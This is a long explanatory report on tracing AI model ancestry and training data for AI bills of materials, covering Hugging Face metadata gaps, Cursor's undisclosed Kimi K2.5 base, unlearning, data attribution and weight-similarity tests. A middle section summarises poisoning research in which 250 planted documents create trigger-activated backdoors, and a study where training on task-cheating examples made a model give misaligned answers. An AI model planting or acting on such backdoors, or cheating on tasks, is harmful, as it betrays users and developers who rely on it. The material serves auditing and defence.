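A declared dataset name doesn't always identify a dataset. Jewitt and colleagues kept only the models that at least one user had "liked", then added those models' declared ancestors. The resulting 152,246 models named 12,514 different datasets, and the researchers could match 10,193 of the names (81%) to a dataset on the site. Publishers often wrote an incomplete name, for instance by leaving out the dataset's owner.

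Licence notices could also help trace a model's ancestry. Common open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people reuse material if they keep its copyright notice, which names the rights holder. If everyone kept these notices, a model's files might identify an ancestor that its metadata omits.

Among datasets and models labelled with one of three such licences, only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models included both the licence text and a copyright notice, so there is usually no notice to keep. Where a dataset did have both, its notice appeared in the model's files for 16 of 58 links between a dataset and a model. Where a model had both, its notice appeared in the application's files for 121 of 2,104 links between a model and an application. The sample of 58 links is small, and the search looked for exact wording, so it would have missed rephrased notices. A missing notice means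 an auditor can't use it to trace a model's ancestry, but it isn't necessarily a breach, because it is unsettled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it.

### What an empty field means

About 1.35 million of the models have no base model listed. Some were trained from random weights, so they have no base. Others are fine-tuned or quantized versions whose publishers didn't fill in the field. The metadata looks the same in both cases, so we can't conclude that 70% of models have an undeclared ancestor.

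The dataset field is ambiguous for a different reason. Every trained model learned from some data, but someone who quantizes or merges existing models may add none, and can reasonably leave the field empty and expect readers to look at the ancestors. When Jewitt and colleagues also counted datasets declared by ancestors, they could link 39,942 of their 152,246 models, or 26%, to at least one dataset. Part of the improvement over 7.1% may reflect better documentation of models that people like.

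### Filling the gaps by prediction

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* presents SemFin, a method that uses a model's configuration file to predict missing metadata about the model. Publishers rarely leave this file out because Hugging Face's standard software needs it to rebuild the network before loading the weights.

The researchers compared the names of the settings in these files, ignoring their values, across 317,133 language models. Descendants tended to lose general settings, such as "temperature", and gain specific ones, such as those for quantization. The researchers trained classifiers on the setting names and the tags from each model's page together to predict five fields: the model type, task, training library, licence and reuse method (the operation that produced the model, such as fine-tuning or merging).

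SemFin predicted the model type with 97.7% accuracy and the task with 91.3%. The model-type result is less useful than it sounds because a configuration file normally lists the model type. Simpler methods, which copy a value from related models, produced no prediction for 7.5% to 16.6% of models. SemFin always produces one, even when the evidence is poor.

The researchers then used SemFin to fill in missing reuse methods and licences for 167,089 models. The number of chains with traceable reuse methods rose from 31,795 to 131,788, about four times as many. The 75.9% expansion reported in the paper is the new chains' share of the final total, not the increase over the original count. Fine-tuning had been heavily under-reported and became the most common pattern.

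However, publishers had already declared the links between these models, and SemFin predicted only the type of each link, so it doesn't discover any ancestors. If a publisher never named the base model, SemFin might predict that the model is fine-tuned, but not which model it was fine-tuned from.

An inferred field is a prediction. An auditor can hold a publisher to a licence it declared, but nobody is accountable for a predicted licence, and a company that relied on a wrong one could not show that it had permission. Errors also accumulate along a chain. If each label has an independent 90% chance of being right, all three labels in a three-step chain are right only 73% of the time. Researchers also cannot measure accuracy on models whose true values nobody knows, and those models may differ from the ones whose publishers filled in the fields.

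An AI BOM should therefore mark inferred values and name the method that produced them. Otherwise, someone could copy a prediction into the ordinary metadata, where later readers would mistake it for the publisher's declaration. The paper also suggests showing predictions to publishers when they upload a model. This seems the safest use, because a publisher who knows the answer can confirm or correct the prediction.

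### Reading the model card

Publishers sometimes name the base model only in the text of the model card, the page that describes the model. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, tested how often a program could find it there. The program ignored the metadata, extracted all model identifiers from the text and ranked them in order of appearance. It found the correct base in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases, nearly always as the first identifier. A method that predicts links from the pattern of other links in the graph ranked the correct base first in 44.2% of cases.

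This evidence is better than a prediction from settings because an auditor can read the sentence and check whether the program interpreted it correctly. But every test case had a known base, and 94% were fine-tuned models. Publishers who declare a base in the metadata are probably also more likely to mention it in the text, so the method might recover fewer than 54% of undeclared ancestors. It could also produce false ancestors. If the card for a model trained from scratch names a competitor for comparison, a program that takes the first identifier would record that competitor as the base.

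### How gaps compound

A chain of ancestry is complete only if publishers declare every link in it. Suppose they declare each link with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that a chain of k links is complete is then 0.7ᵏ. This is about 34% for three links and about 6% for eight, the length of the longest chains that Adhikesaven and colleagues recovered.

The figure of 0.7 is an illustration, and real gaps are unlikely to be independent. A careful company that made every model in a chain probably declared all the links, while a careless one may have declared none. This clustering makes complete histories more common than the formula predicts. Branches make them less common, because a full explosion needs every link on every branch. If each link has a 0.7 chance of being declared and gaps are independent, a history with 20 links has less than a 0.1% chance of being complete.

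A missing link ends that branch of the explosion. On a three-step chain, the auditor would find about 1.5 of the three ancestors on average (0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343). The last model found might be mistaken for one trained from scratch, but the auditor knows where the search stopped and can ask that model's publisher what it was built from.

An implosion is harder to repair. Suppose a flawed base model has 1,000 descendants, each with a single route back to it:

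| Steps from the base | Descendants | Chance that every link is declared | Expected number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| 2 | 300 | 49% | 147 |
| 3 | 600 | 34.3% | 206 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 423 |

The auditor gets a list of about 423 models, with nothing to show that another 577 are missing, and can't ask the missing models' publishers without knowing who they are. If a popular fine-tuned version doesn't name its base, every model made from it is missing from the list too.

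A factory with incomplete parts records could still consult its sales invoices, but free model downloads don't leave any. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, both of the US House of Representatives, ran into this problem when they investigated American companies' use of Chinese models. They warn in their joint report that a company can download a model, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committees' chairmen want to limit the use of Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but companies can do the same with downloadable models from any country.

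According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional committees that they had never paid a Chinese model developer or had a commercial agreement with one. DoorDash still reported deploying 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. A company can therefore answer an implosion query about its own systems, but outsiders learned the answer only because Congress asked. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees recommend an AI BOM and a standard for recording where models come from.

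Auditors can check which models public software uses without waiting for declarations. Jewitt and colleagues searched code on GitHub, a site where developers share programs, for the names of Hugging Face models. Since a name alone might be only a passing mention, they then checked that each program contained instructions to load the model, which confirmed 167,959 applications. The search covered only ordinary Python files. Adding notebooks, a format popular for experiments, would have increased the number of candidate applications by 28%. The search also couldn't reach private code, where companies like Airbnb run their models.

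### Composer 2 and its unnamed base

The public knows less about closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Outsiders have no configuration file to analyse, and developers often describe the training data only in general terms and may not even name the base model.

In March 2026, Anysphere, the US company that makes the AI coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2. VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that the announcement didn't mention Composer 2's base, Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer called Fynn discovered the base within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed the requests, one of which contained the model's identifier.

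Cursor then confirmed the link. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive's estimate that about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base. On that estimate, Cursor's own training would have used about three times as much as Moonshot's, well above the EU's threshold of a third for a new model. Even with that much additional training, an explosion of Composer 2 has to include Kimi K2.5.

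Both companies knew about the missing derivation edge, but a customer who read the announcement wouldn't have learned of it. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduces a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a hosting company.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* credits much of the model's improvement to the company's first "continued pretraining" run. A developer can only continue pretraining a model that already exists, so an experienced auditor could have recorded an undisclosed ancestor at that point, without knowing which one. Customers also had a practical reason to want the ancestor's name. In a forum thread called *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user quoted a condition in Kimi's licence that requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than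 $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the Kimi name prominently. Moonshot's statement doesn't make clear whether that condition applied to Cursor, since a commercial agreement can replace the terms of a public licence.

Cursor has since become more open about the base model. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush names Kimi K2.5 as the base and outlines the two phases of training that followed. Cursor also names it on the page for the next version, Composer 2.5. An explosion of Composer 2 can now reach its base model. However, Rush describes the data for continued pre-training only as a mix that emphasises code, which doesn't identify a dataset that an auditor could look up.

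### Why developers withhold ancestry

Competition is a common reason for publishers to withhold details of a model's ancestry. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 cited both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out how the company built the training dataset. A carefully chosen data mix can take a lot of work, and a rival could save time by copying it.

This is a better argument for withholding the exact mix than the name of a base model. Knowing that Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5 doesn't give a competitor Cursor's training data or methods. Developers can also disclose sensitive details in confidence, as the EU already requires for some documentation. That would help a regulator explode one model, but to implode from a poisoned dataset, somebody would have to search every developer's confidential records together.

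The safety argument for withholding training details is that they could help others build dangerous models or show attackers which public sources are worth poisoning. This is a reasonable concern about a full recipe, but a dataset's name and hash reveal much less. If publishers don't disclose even those, companies that use a model trained on poisoned data can't find out that they are affected when someone discovers the poisoning.

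Developers also have a legal reason to say little, because a published list of datasets could help someone sue while the law is unsettled. Jewitt and colleagues point to two US cases from 2025 with different outcomes. One court rejected Ross Intelligence's argument that its use of Thomson Reuters material was "fair use", an exception to copyright, while another partly accepted Meta's fair use argument.

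Jewitt and colleagues argue that good licence records reduce this risk, because a developer can point to a permission instead of relying on an expensive and uncertain defence. That is true for developers who have permission, but those who trained on material without it still have a reason to leave the dataset out. Voluntary records are therefore likely to lack some of the datasets that auditors most need to find.

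## Training data as a component that cannot be separated

If a developer disclosed every dataset, with a hash and a date for each, an explosion would return a complete list. An auditor would still have to work out what each entry means, because a dataset isn't in a model the way a screw is in a lamp.

### Four properties of a part

A screw has four properties that make its line in the BOM useful. It has a boundary, so anyone can tell where the screw stops and the steel plate begins. It is still present in the finished lamp. People can count or weigh it. A mechanic can replace it without rebuilding the rest of the lamp. The table applies the same tests to five things that go into an AI system, including the tokenizer, the file that splits text into tokens and gives each one a number.

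| Component | Boundary | Persists in the product | Countable amount | Replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter kept separate | Yes, its own file | Yes | Yes | Yes, by one trained for the same base |
| Tokenizer | Yes, its own file | Yes | Yes, a fixed list of tokens | Only with further training |
| Retrieval store | Yes | Yes | Yes, in documents | Yes |
| Base weights after full fine-tuning | No | In altered form | Only in a merge | Only by repeating the later training |
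| Training dataset | Only before training | Only in fragments | Only before training | Only by retraining |

The tokenizer can almost be treated as a separate component, but a different one would number the tokens differently, and the weights would match those numbers to the wrong tokens. Even adding new tokens for tool calls requires further training of the layers that read and write tokens, according to *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), a study of modular fine-tuning.

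Documents in a retrieval store can be separated from the system, although deleting one can take several steps. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, warn that the same information can survive in search indexes, caches and saved memories. They represent the system as a graph whose edges include copying and derivation, so an operator can find the remaining copies and derived records by running an implosion from the deleted document. The list may be long, but each item is a record that somebody can open and delete.

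Base weights can be separated from a fine-tuned model if the supplier uses a separate adapter, but not after full fine-tuning, which overwrites them. Training datasets are the hardest component to separate, because even an unmodified base model doesn't contain its training data as a distinct part.

Fragments of a dataset can persist in a model trained on it. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) measured this with 10,000 documents from a mathematics dataset. They gave a model trained on that dataset the first 32 tokens of each document and ten attempts to continue it. The model came close to reproducing 1.6% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on the dataset. An auditor could therefore find some recognisable text, but not enough to reconstruct the dataset or establish its boundaries.

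### Small amounts can matter

Nobody can measure how much of a model a dataset makes up, so a record's author might go by each dataset's share of the training tokens and leave out the smallest sources. The EU's summary template is similar in that most developers have to list only the top 10% of scraped domains. Leaving out small sources would be reasonable if a source's effect on the model were roughly proportional to its size.

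In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the ordinary text. The documents planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The behaviour here was producing gibberish, which is harmless and easy to measure.

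A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. The 250 came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the share had determined the result, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning an existing Llama model.

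A rule that exempted any source below 0.001% of the training data would therefore have left these 250 documents off the largest model's list. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because their share shrinks as developers train on more data.

The experiments covered simple backdoors and models much smaller than today's largest, so the figure of 250 can't be assumed to hold for other attacks or larger models. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch languages. Most groups of 250 web pages presumably have no noticeable effect. Token counts are worth recording, but they don't show which sources an auditor can ignore.

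### Effects that don't add up

The factory's calculation also assumes that contributions can be summed, as the units of C were along the three routes to P. An auditor who applied that assumption to datasets would test each one separately and approve a model if all its datasets passed.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that a dataset's effect can depend on the other data it is mixed with. They instructed a Qwen model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users or for nobody in particular. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

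Longer training doesn't explain the change. Repeating the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps still produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German at a rate of at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% when all were clean, 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and 0% when all were poisoned.

The researchers explain this with a regression model. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, a model scores each prompt for German by adding 3a if the prompt is a number task and b if it mentions Michael. Training fits the examples while keeping a² + b² as small as possible.

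- Every poisoned example has both features and needs a score of 1, so 3a + b = 1. The smallest solution is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. An everyday question that mentions Michael then scores only 0.1.
- Clean examples are number tasks without the name, and they need a score of 0. This forces a to 0 and b to 1, so the same everyday question now scores 1.

The model learns from the clean data that German goes with the name, not the task. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with harmful behaviour. They trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with a system prompt that asked it to cheat. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When most of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%.

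The effect has limits. It was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and in one run with 100,000 poisoned lists, a smaller Gemma model learned the German habit from those lists alone. The effect also seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data made little difference. A likely explanation is that their training data always contained plenty of text without the trigger, so the model already had the contrast it needed.

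Two datasets can each have no effect alone but a large effect together, and assigning a separate number to each dataset cannot describe this. A BOM can still help if it lists all the inputs to a training run together, as the CycloneDX and SPDX records for Clinic 7B do. An auditor who learns that two datasets are dangerous in combination can implode both and look for the models that appear in both results. But someone has to discover the combination first, and 100 datasets make 4,950 possible pairs.

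### Replacing a dataset

The reliable way to replace a dataset is to train again without it. How much work this takes depends on the stage at which the data was used. If the developers of Olmo 3 Think found a fault in its fine-tuning data, they could return to the base checkpoint and repeat only the later stages. If the fault were in the pre-training data, they would have to restart training from the beginning.

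Machine unlearning tries to get the same result more cheaply by altering the finished model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term should apply only when the developer specifies which data to remove and compares the result with retraining. If D is the training data and F the part to forget, exact unlearning requires

Unlearn(Train(D), F) to have the same distribution as Train(D without F)

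The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so even two retraining runs on the same data produce different weights. Approximate unlearning allows a small, stated difference between the two distributions.

Current unlearning methods for large language models don't reliably reach this standard. *Hubble* (2025) provides models trained with and without certain inserted passages, so researchers can compare a model after unlearning with one trained without them. The paper tests three unlearning methods on a model with 8 billion weights. All three moved the model closer to the one trained without the passages, but none matched it while leaving the rest of the model's performance intact.

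Training data is hard to separate partly because sources overlap. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) tested two common methods for removing single Wikipedia articles from a model. Both methods damaged facts shared with other articles at about the same rate as facts found only in the target article. In a separate test, it used one of the methods to remove the Harry Potter books, and fewer than ten steps of fine-tuning on part of the text reversed the removal.

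Training order is another obstacle. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied unlearning methods that use only the data to be forgotten. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to one dataset. The loss of accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 20% between orders. The dataset was generally slowest to unlearn when it had come last in training.

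They also proved a version of this for a simple linear model. With one weight, the gap between two models trained on data in different orders is (1 + m)ᵗ times its original size after t steps of unlearning, where m depends on the data and the step size. If m is 0.1, twenty steps make the gap 6.7 times larger. After enough steps, at most one of the two models can be close to the retrained one. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use the remaining data or that prepare for removal during training.

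Test scores can make unlearning look more successful than it is. Yoon and colleagues note that many benchmarks check only whether the model stops giving certain answers, and a model can pass by refusing. They describe a hypothetical model trained on a mathematical reasoning dataset that its developer had no right to use. After unlearning, the model might no longer answer the questions in that dataset but still use skills it learned there to solve other problems. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that some language models score well but produce gibberish, or refuse in ways that a model without the knowledge probably wouldn't.

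A model that has undergone unlearning can also differ internally from a retrained one when their scores are similar. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) compares the two kinds of model for image classification. Most unlearning methods came close to retraining on the usual accuracy tests, but some produced models with noticeably different features. The method that scored worst on those tests came closest to retraining when the models were reused for other tasks.

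*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) finds that rebuilding the retrained model, which serves as the standard of comparison, could shift its scores on individual facts by 0.93 on a natural logarithmic scale. This is equivalent to changing a probability by a factor of about 2.5. An auditor who compares an unlearned model with only one retrained model might mistake this variation for a failure of unlearning, or use it to excuse a real failure.

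When a developer runs an unlearning procedure on a model, the AI BOM should keep the dataset's edge, add the new model as a descendant of the old one, and record the procedure and its test results. An implosion from the dataset will then still return the new model, and the auditor can judge whether the evidence of removal is good enough.

### Attribution as a substitute for quantity

Data attribution provides the closest thing to a quantity for each training example. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines an example's influence as how much a chosen behaviour of the model changes when the example is given more or less weight in training. The behaviour could be the probability of one answer, so the same example can have a large influence on one answer and none on another.

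The direct way to measure influence is to leave out one example, retrain and compare, but a million examples would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

change in behaviour if we remove example z ≈ (1/n) g · H⁻¹ g_z

Here n is the number of examples, g measures how the behaviour changes as each weight changes, and g_z measures how the model's error on example z changes as each weight changes. H measures how the slope of the average training error changes around the current weights.

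Suppose a model has one weight that learns the average of its training data. If the data are 2, 4, 4 and 10, the weight is 5. Removing the 10 and retraining lowers the weight to 3.33, a change of −1.67. Here g and H are both 1 and g_z is 5 − 10 = −5, so the formula estimates a change of −5/4 = −1.25. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, but it understates the change because it extends a straight line from the current model, while the true relationship is curved.

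H has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 32 billion weights, that makes about 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Other methods train many models on random subsets of the data and work out which examples account for the differences.

Researchers usually check attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score. They train new models on random subsets of the data and predict each model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset. They compare the predicted order of the outputs with the actual order. A linear datamodeling score of 1 means the orders match perfectly, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated.

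*MAGIC* (2025) presents a method for estimating how a model would behave if part of its training data were left out. The method scored close to 1 when the researchers left out a small part, such as 1%, while earlier methods often scored below 0.4. It became less accurate when they left out 20%. Many of the datasets in an AI BOM are large. High-quality web pages alone make up 22.5% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix, so an auditor estimating the effect of removing them would be in the range where the method is less accurate.

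If two documents state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, so both get an attribution score near zero, even though removing both could erase the fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundancy, which is common in web data, makes attribution less accurate. The paper also notes that random variation between training runs makes retrained models an unreliable target.

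A more basic limitation is that attribution scores depend on the rest of the training data. In the German experiment, removing the 5,000 poisoned lists from the full mixture would remove the backdoor, so the lists should have a large influence. In a model trained on those lists alone, they have almost no influence on the same behaviour. A supplier therefore can't measure a dataset's influence once and attach that number to it.

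*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several attribution methods and report the one that supports their claim. An AI BOM that includes an influence score should therefore name the exact model, the behaviour and the method, and give the result of a retraining test. Attribution also requires the training examples, so it can't reveal a dataset the developer hasn't disclosed. Outsiders who suspect that a model was trained on an undisclosed dataset have to look for traces of it in the model's outputs.

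### How factories handle blended materials

Process manufacturers dealt with inseparable components long before AI. Nobody can take one farm's wheat back out of a sack of flour, so these manufacturers rely on recipes and lot traces. When a lot turns out to be contaminated, they recall every batch that contains any of it.

The size of the recall depends on how widely the factory spread the lot. Suppose a mill has four 100 kg lots of grain and makes four 100 kg batches of flour. If it makes each batch from a single lot and one lot is contaminated, it has to recall 100 kg. If it puts 25 kg of every lot into every batch, it has to recall all 400 kg, even though only a quarter of the grain was bad.

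Dupuy, Botta-Genoulaz and Guinet (2005), in *Batch dispersion model to optimise traceability in food industry*, turned this into an optimisation problem for a French sausage maker, which takes meat apart and recombines it. Their model plans production to reduce the amount recalled and the number of batches behind each product. The same idea could help chocolate makers. A study described in ConfectioneryNews' *Engineers flag up processing, traceability methods to lower chocolate recalls* (2011) estimated that better information about the source of the raw material would make recalls 55% or 99% smaller, and recommended mixing fewer batches of cocoa beans.

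AI developers can limit dispersion too. If a company makes a base model and ten fine-tuned versions of it, a dataset used in pre-training reaches all eleven models, while one used only to fine-tune a single version reaches just that version. A developer with doubts about a dataset could therefore add it late, or use it only to train an adapter, so that any later recall would involve fewer models.

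Buyers of blended goods also need to know what a label such as "organic" means. The international standard *Chain of custody* (ISO, 2020) defines five classes for this purpose. The table applies them to a mill that receives 25 tonnes of organic grain and 75 tonnes of ordinary grain.

| Class | What the mill does | What a buyer knows about one sack |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Mills one farm's organic grain by itself | It is all organic, and which farm it came from |
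| Segregated | Mixes organic grain from several farms, but nothing else | It is all organic |
| Controlled blending | Mixes organic and ordinary grain in a fixed ratio | It is 25% organic |
| Mass balance | Lets the ratio vary but balances the totals over a set period | Sacks are 25% organic on average, but this one may not be |
| Book and claim | Sells organic certificates separately from the flour | Nothing about the flour itself |

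A data mix fits controlled blending before training because the developer knows what share of the tokens came from each source. The trained weights don't fit any of the five classes. Controlled blending requires a known proportion in every part of the output, and no part of a model is 22.5% web pages. Mass balance doesn't fit either, because a developer who trained on 25% licensed text can't identify a quarter of the model's answers as the licensed ones.

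The developer can still accurately state what went into training, such as "22.5% of the midtraining tokens were high-quality web pages", or what was absent, such as "no patient records went into any stage". A claim of absence works like the segregated class, because the developer has to keep patient records out of every input, including the base model's training data.

BSI (2020), the UK's national standards body, explains that a whole supply chain can be described only by the weakest class used anywhere in it. By the same rule, checking its own clinic letters wouldn't be enough for the supplier of Clinic 7B to promise that its model contains no patient records from other hospitals. If the data behind Base 7B are unpublished, the supplier could make that promise only for the fine-tuning stage.

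### Training models so that data can be removed

These limits apply to ordinary training, but developers can design models differently. One approach adapts the mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers consist of several parallel networks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. Despite the name, an ordinary expert doesn't correspond to a subject or a dataset. *EMO* (2026) finds that the performance of standard models drops by more than 10% when developers keep only a quarter of the experts.

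Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo so that each expert does correspond to a dataset. Each data owner starts with the same public model, adds one expert and trains only that expert and its entry in the router, leaving everything else frozen. The owners then combine their experts, and each layer of experts computes

y = Σ pᵢMᵢ(x)

where Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and pᵢ is the weight the router gives it. Deleting an expert removes its term from the sum, along with the effect of its dataset. When the researchers deleted the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on most other tasks.

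They measured the cost with four datasets and 24 tasks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo without extra router training | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo with extra router training | 47.8 |
| Joint training with the same computing power on half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training on the same data with about twice the computing power | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo scored 3.7 points lower than joint training on the same data, but some of that gap may come from the difference in computing power, since FlexOlmo was slightly ahead when computing power was equal. The extra training adjusts all the router entries together, so the version without it has cleaner separation but scores another 1.1 points lower. FlexOlmo also takes more computation to run. The full version with eight experts uses 20 billion weights for each token, while the public model it started from has 7 billion in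 total.

The separation covers only the data in the added experts. The public model's trillion training tokens are as thoroughly mixed as in any other model, while each expert added 50 billion. Fine-tuning also weakens the separation. *Train Separately, Merge Together* found that freezing the shared layers doesn't work during fine-tuning, so the developers trained a copy of those layers with each expert and averaged the copies. Deleting an expert later would not remove its data's effect on that average.

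Ghosal and colleagues separate data much more finely. Each layer of their model has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 that are active only for certain sources. A random number generator assigns each Wikipedia article 100 neurons from the pool based on its title, so the title works a little like a part number. Two articles share only one or two of these neurons on average. During training, facts found in one article tend to be stored in that article's neurons, while facts repeated across articles tend to be stored in the neurons that are always active.

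They trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million articles this way. Switching off an article's neurons removed the facts found only there and kept the facts it shared with others. The result closely matched that of retraining without the article. The model averaged 56.0% on four standard tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size, so the separation didn't measurably lower its scores. Switching a source on and off could also be a simple form of attribution, although the researchers haven't yet tested how reliable this is.

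Nobody has shown that this works in much larger models, or that the separation survives fine-tuning. The developer also has to decide what counts as a source before pre-training begins. If each publisher is one source, the developer has no ready way to remove a single article. Developers who start from an existing base model can add removable datasets with FlexOlmo's method, as Shi and colleagues did with an OLMo 2 checkpoint, but the method can't separate the data the base was already trained on.

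## Testing declared ancestry from weights and outputs

An auditor can often find evidence that a fine-tuned model came from a particular base model, even though they can't recover the base model from it. Suppose the supplier of Clinic 7B names Base 7B as the model's ancestor. If both sets of weights are available, the auditor can compare them to test that claim without relying on the supplier's word. If customers can reach Clinic 7B only through an API, the auditor has to compare its answers with those of Base 7B, which gives weaker evidence. Testing whether the clinic letters were part of the training data is harder still.

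### Why fine-tuned weights stay close to their base

Pre-training starts from random weights. Many different sets of weights work about equally well, and the set a training run reaches depends on its starting point. Two models that start from different random weights therefore end up with weights that don't match position by position, even if they train on the same data. Fine-tuning starts from the finished base weights and usually changes each of them only slightly.

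A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity between two lists of weights, a and b:

cosine = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

The cosine similarity of two lists of weights is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a base model has the weights 3, −1 and 2, and a fine-tuned version has 3.1, −0.9 and 1.9. Their cosine is 14 / √(14 × 14.03), or 0.999. A third model with the weights −1, 2 and 2.5 has a cosine of 0 with the base, because −3 − 2 + 5 = 0.

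Real models show the same contrast. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.998 between Mistral 7B and a 4-bit quantized copy, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, scored 0.9998 against its base, so light fine-tuning can change the weights less than quantization does. The cosine is therefore better for detecting an edge than for identifying the operation it represents.

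### Testing for independence

An auditor also needs a rule for deciding when a similarity is too high to be chance. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test the null hypothesis that two models were trained from independent random weights. Their tests produce a p-value, the probability of finding at least as much similarity as was observed if the null hypothesis is true.

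To calculate it, they use the fact that the nodes inside a layer, known as hidden units, have no natural order. Random starting weights don't favour any order, and ordinary training methods treat all the units alike. The same model with its units in a different order would therefore have been an equally likely result of training. The simplest test makes T copies of one model with the units in random orders and compares each copy with the other model:

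p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

If the original is more similar to the other model than any of 99 copies is, p is 1/100. Getting a smaller p-value this way takes more copies, so the researchers also designed a faster test. It pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the pairs tend to sit at the same positions. For unrelated models the pairing is effectively random, so a standard formula gives the p-value. The test then combines the results from all the layers.

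Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. The models were related in 69 pairs, and the faster tests gave all 69 a p-value too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. Unrelated pairs got ordinary values such as 0.36 and 0.60. The related models included Llemma, which was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on.

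These p-values are exact only if the assumptions about random starting weights and equal treatment of units hold for at least one of the two models, so the developer of Base 7B can run the test without knowing how the supplier trained Clinic 7B. The models must also have the same architecture. For models with different architectures, the researchers offer another test that doesn't guarantee exact p-values. Its results on 141 unrelated pairs still behaved much like p-values, and it could identify the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

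A tiny p-value rules out independence, but it doesn't show whether the first model descends from the second, the second from the first, or both from the same base. The result therefore supports only an undirected link, like the "variants" category in CycloneDX. An explosion or implosion can't follow such a link until somebody establishes its direction.

### Recovering direction and family trees

An earlier paper, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024), also tried to recover the direction of descent between models. It found that the distance between two models' weights closely tracked the number of fine-tuning steps between them, with a correlation of 0.99 in a family of 21 models.

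Distance is the same in both directions, so they looked for something that changes steadily during training. They chose kurtosis, which measures how much a set of weights is dominated by a few extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)²

where w is a weight and μ is the mean. Weights split evenly between −1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1, while seven zeros with a −3 and a 3 have a kurtosis of 4.5. In their experiments, kurtosis rose during general pre-training and fell during specialised fine-tuning. Of two closely related fine-tuned models, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the ancestor.

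Their program then chooses the set of arrows with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for arrows that conflict with the kurtosis. In four groups of 105 image models, it got between 83% and 100% of the links right. It also recovered all but one of the links between five versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. However, the user had to say which kind of training each model had, and the method allowed only one ancestor per model, so it couldn't represent a merged model such as Olmo 3.

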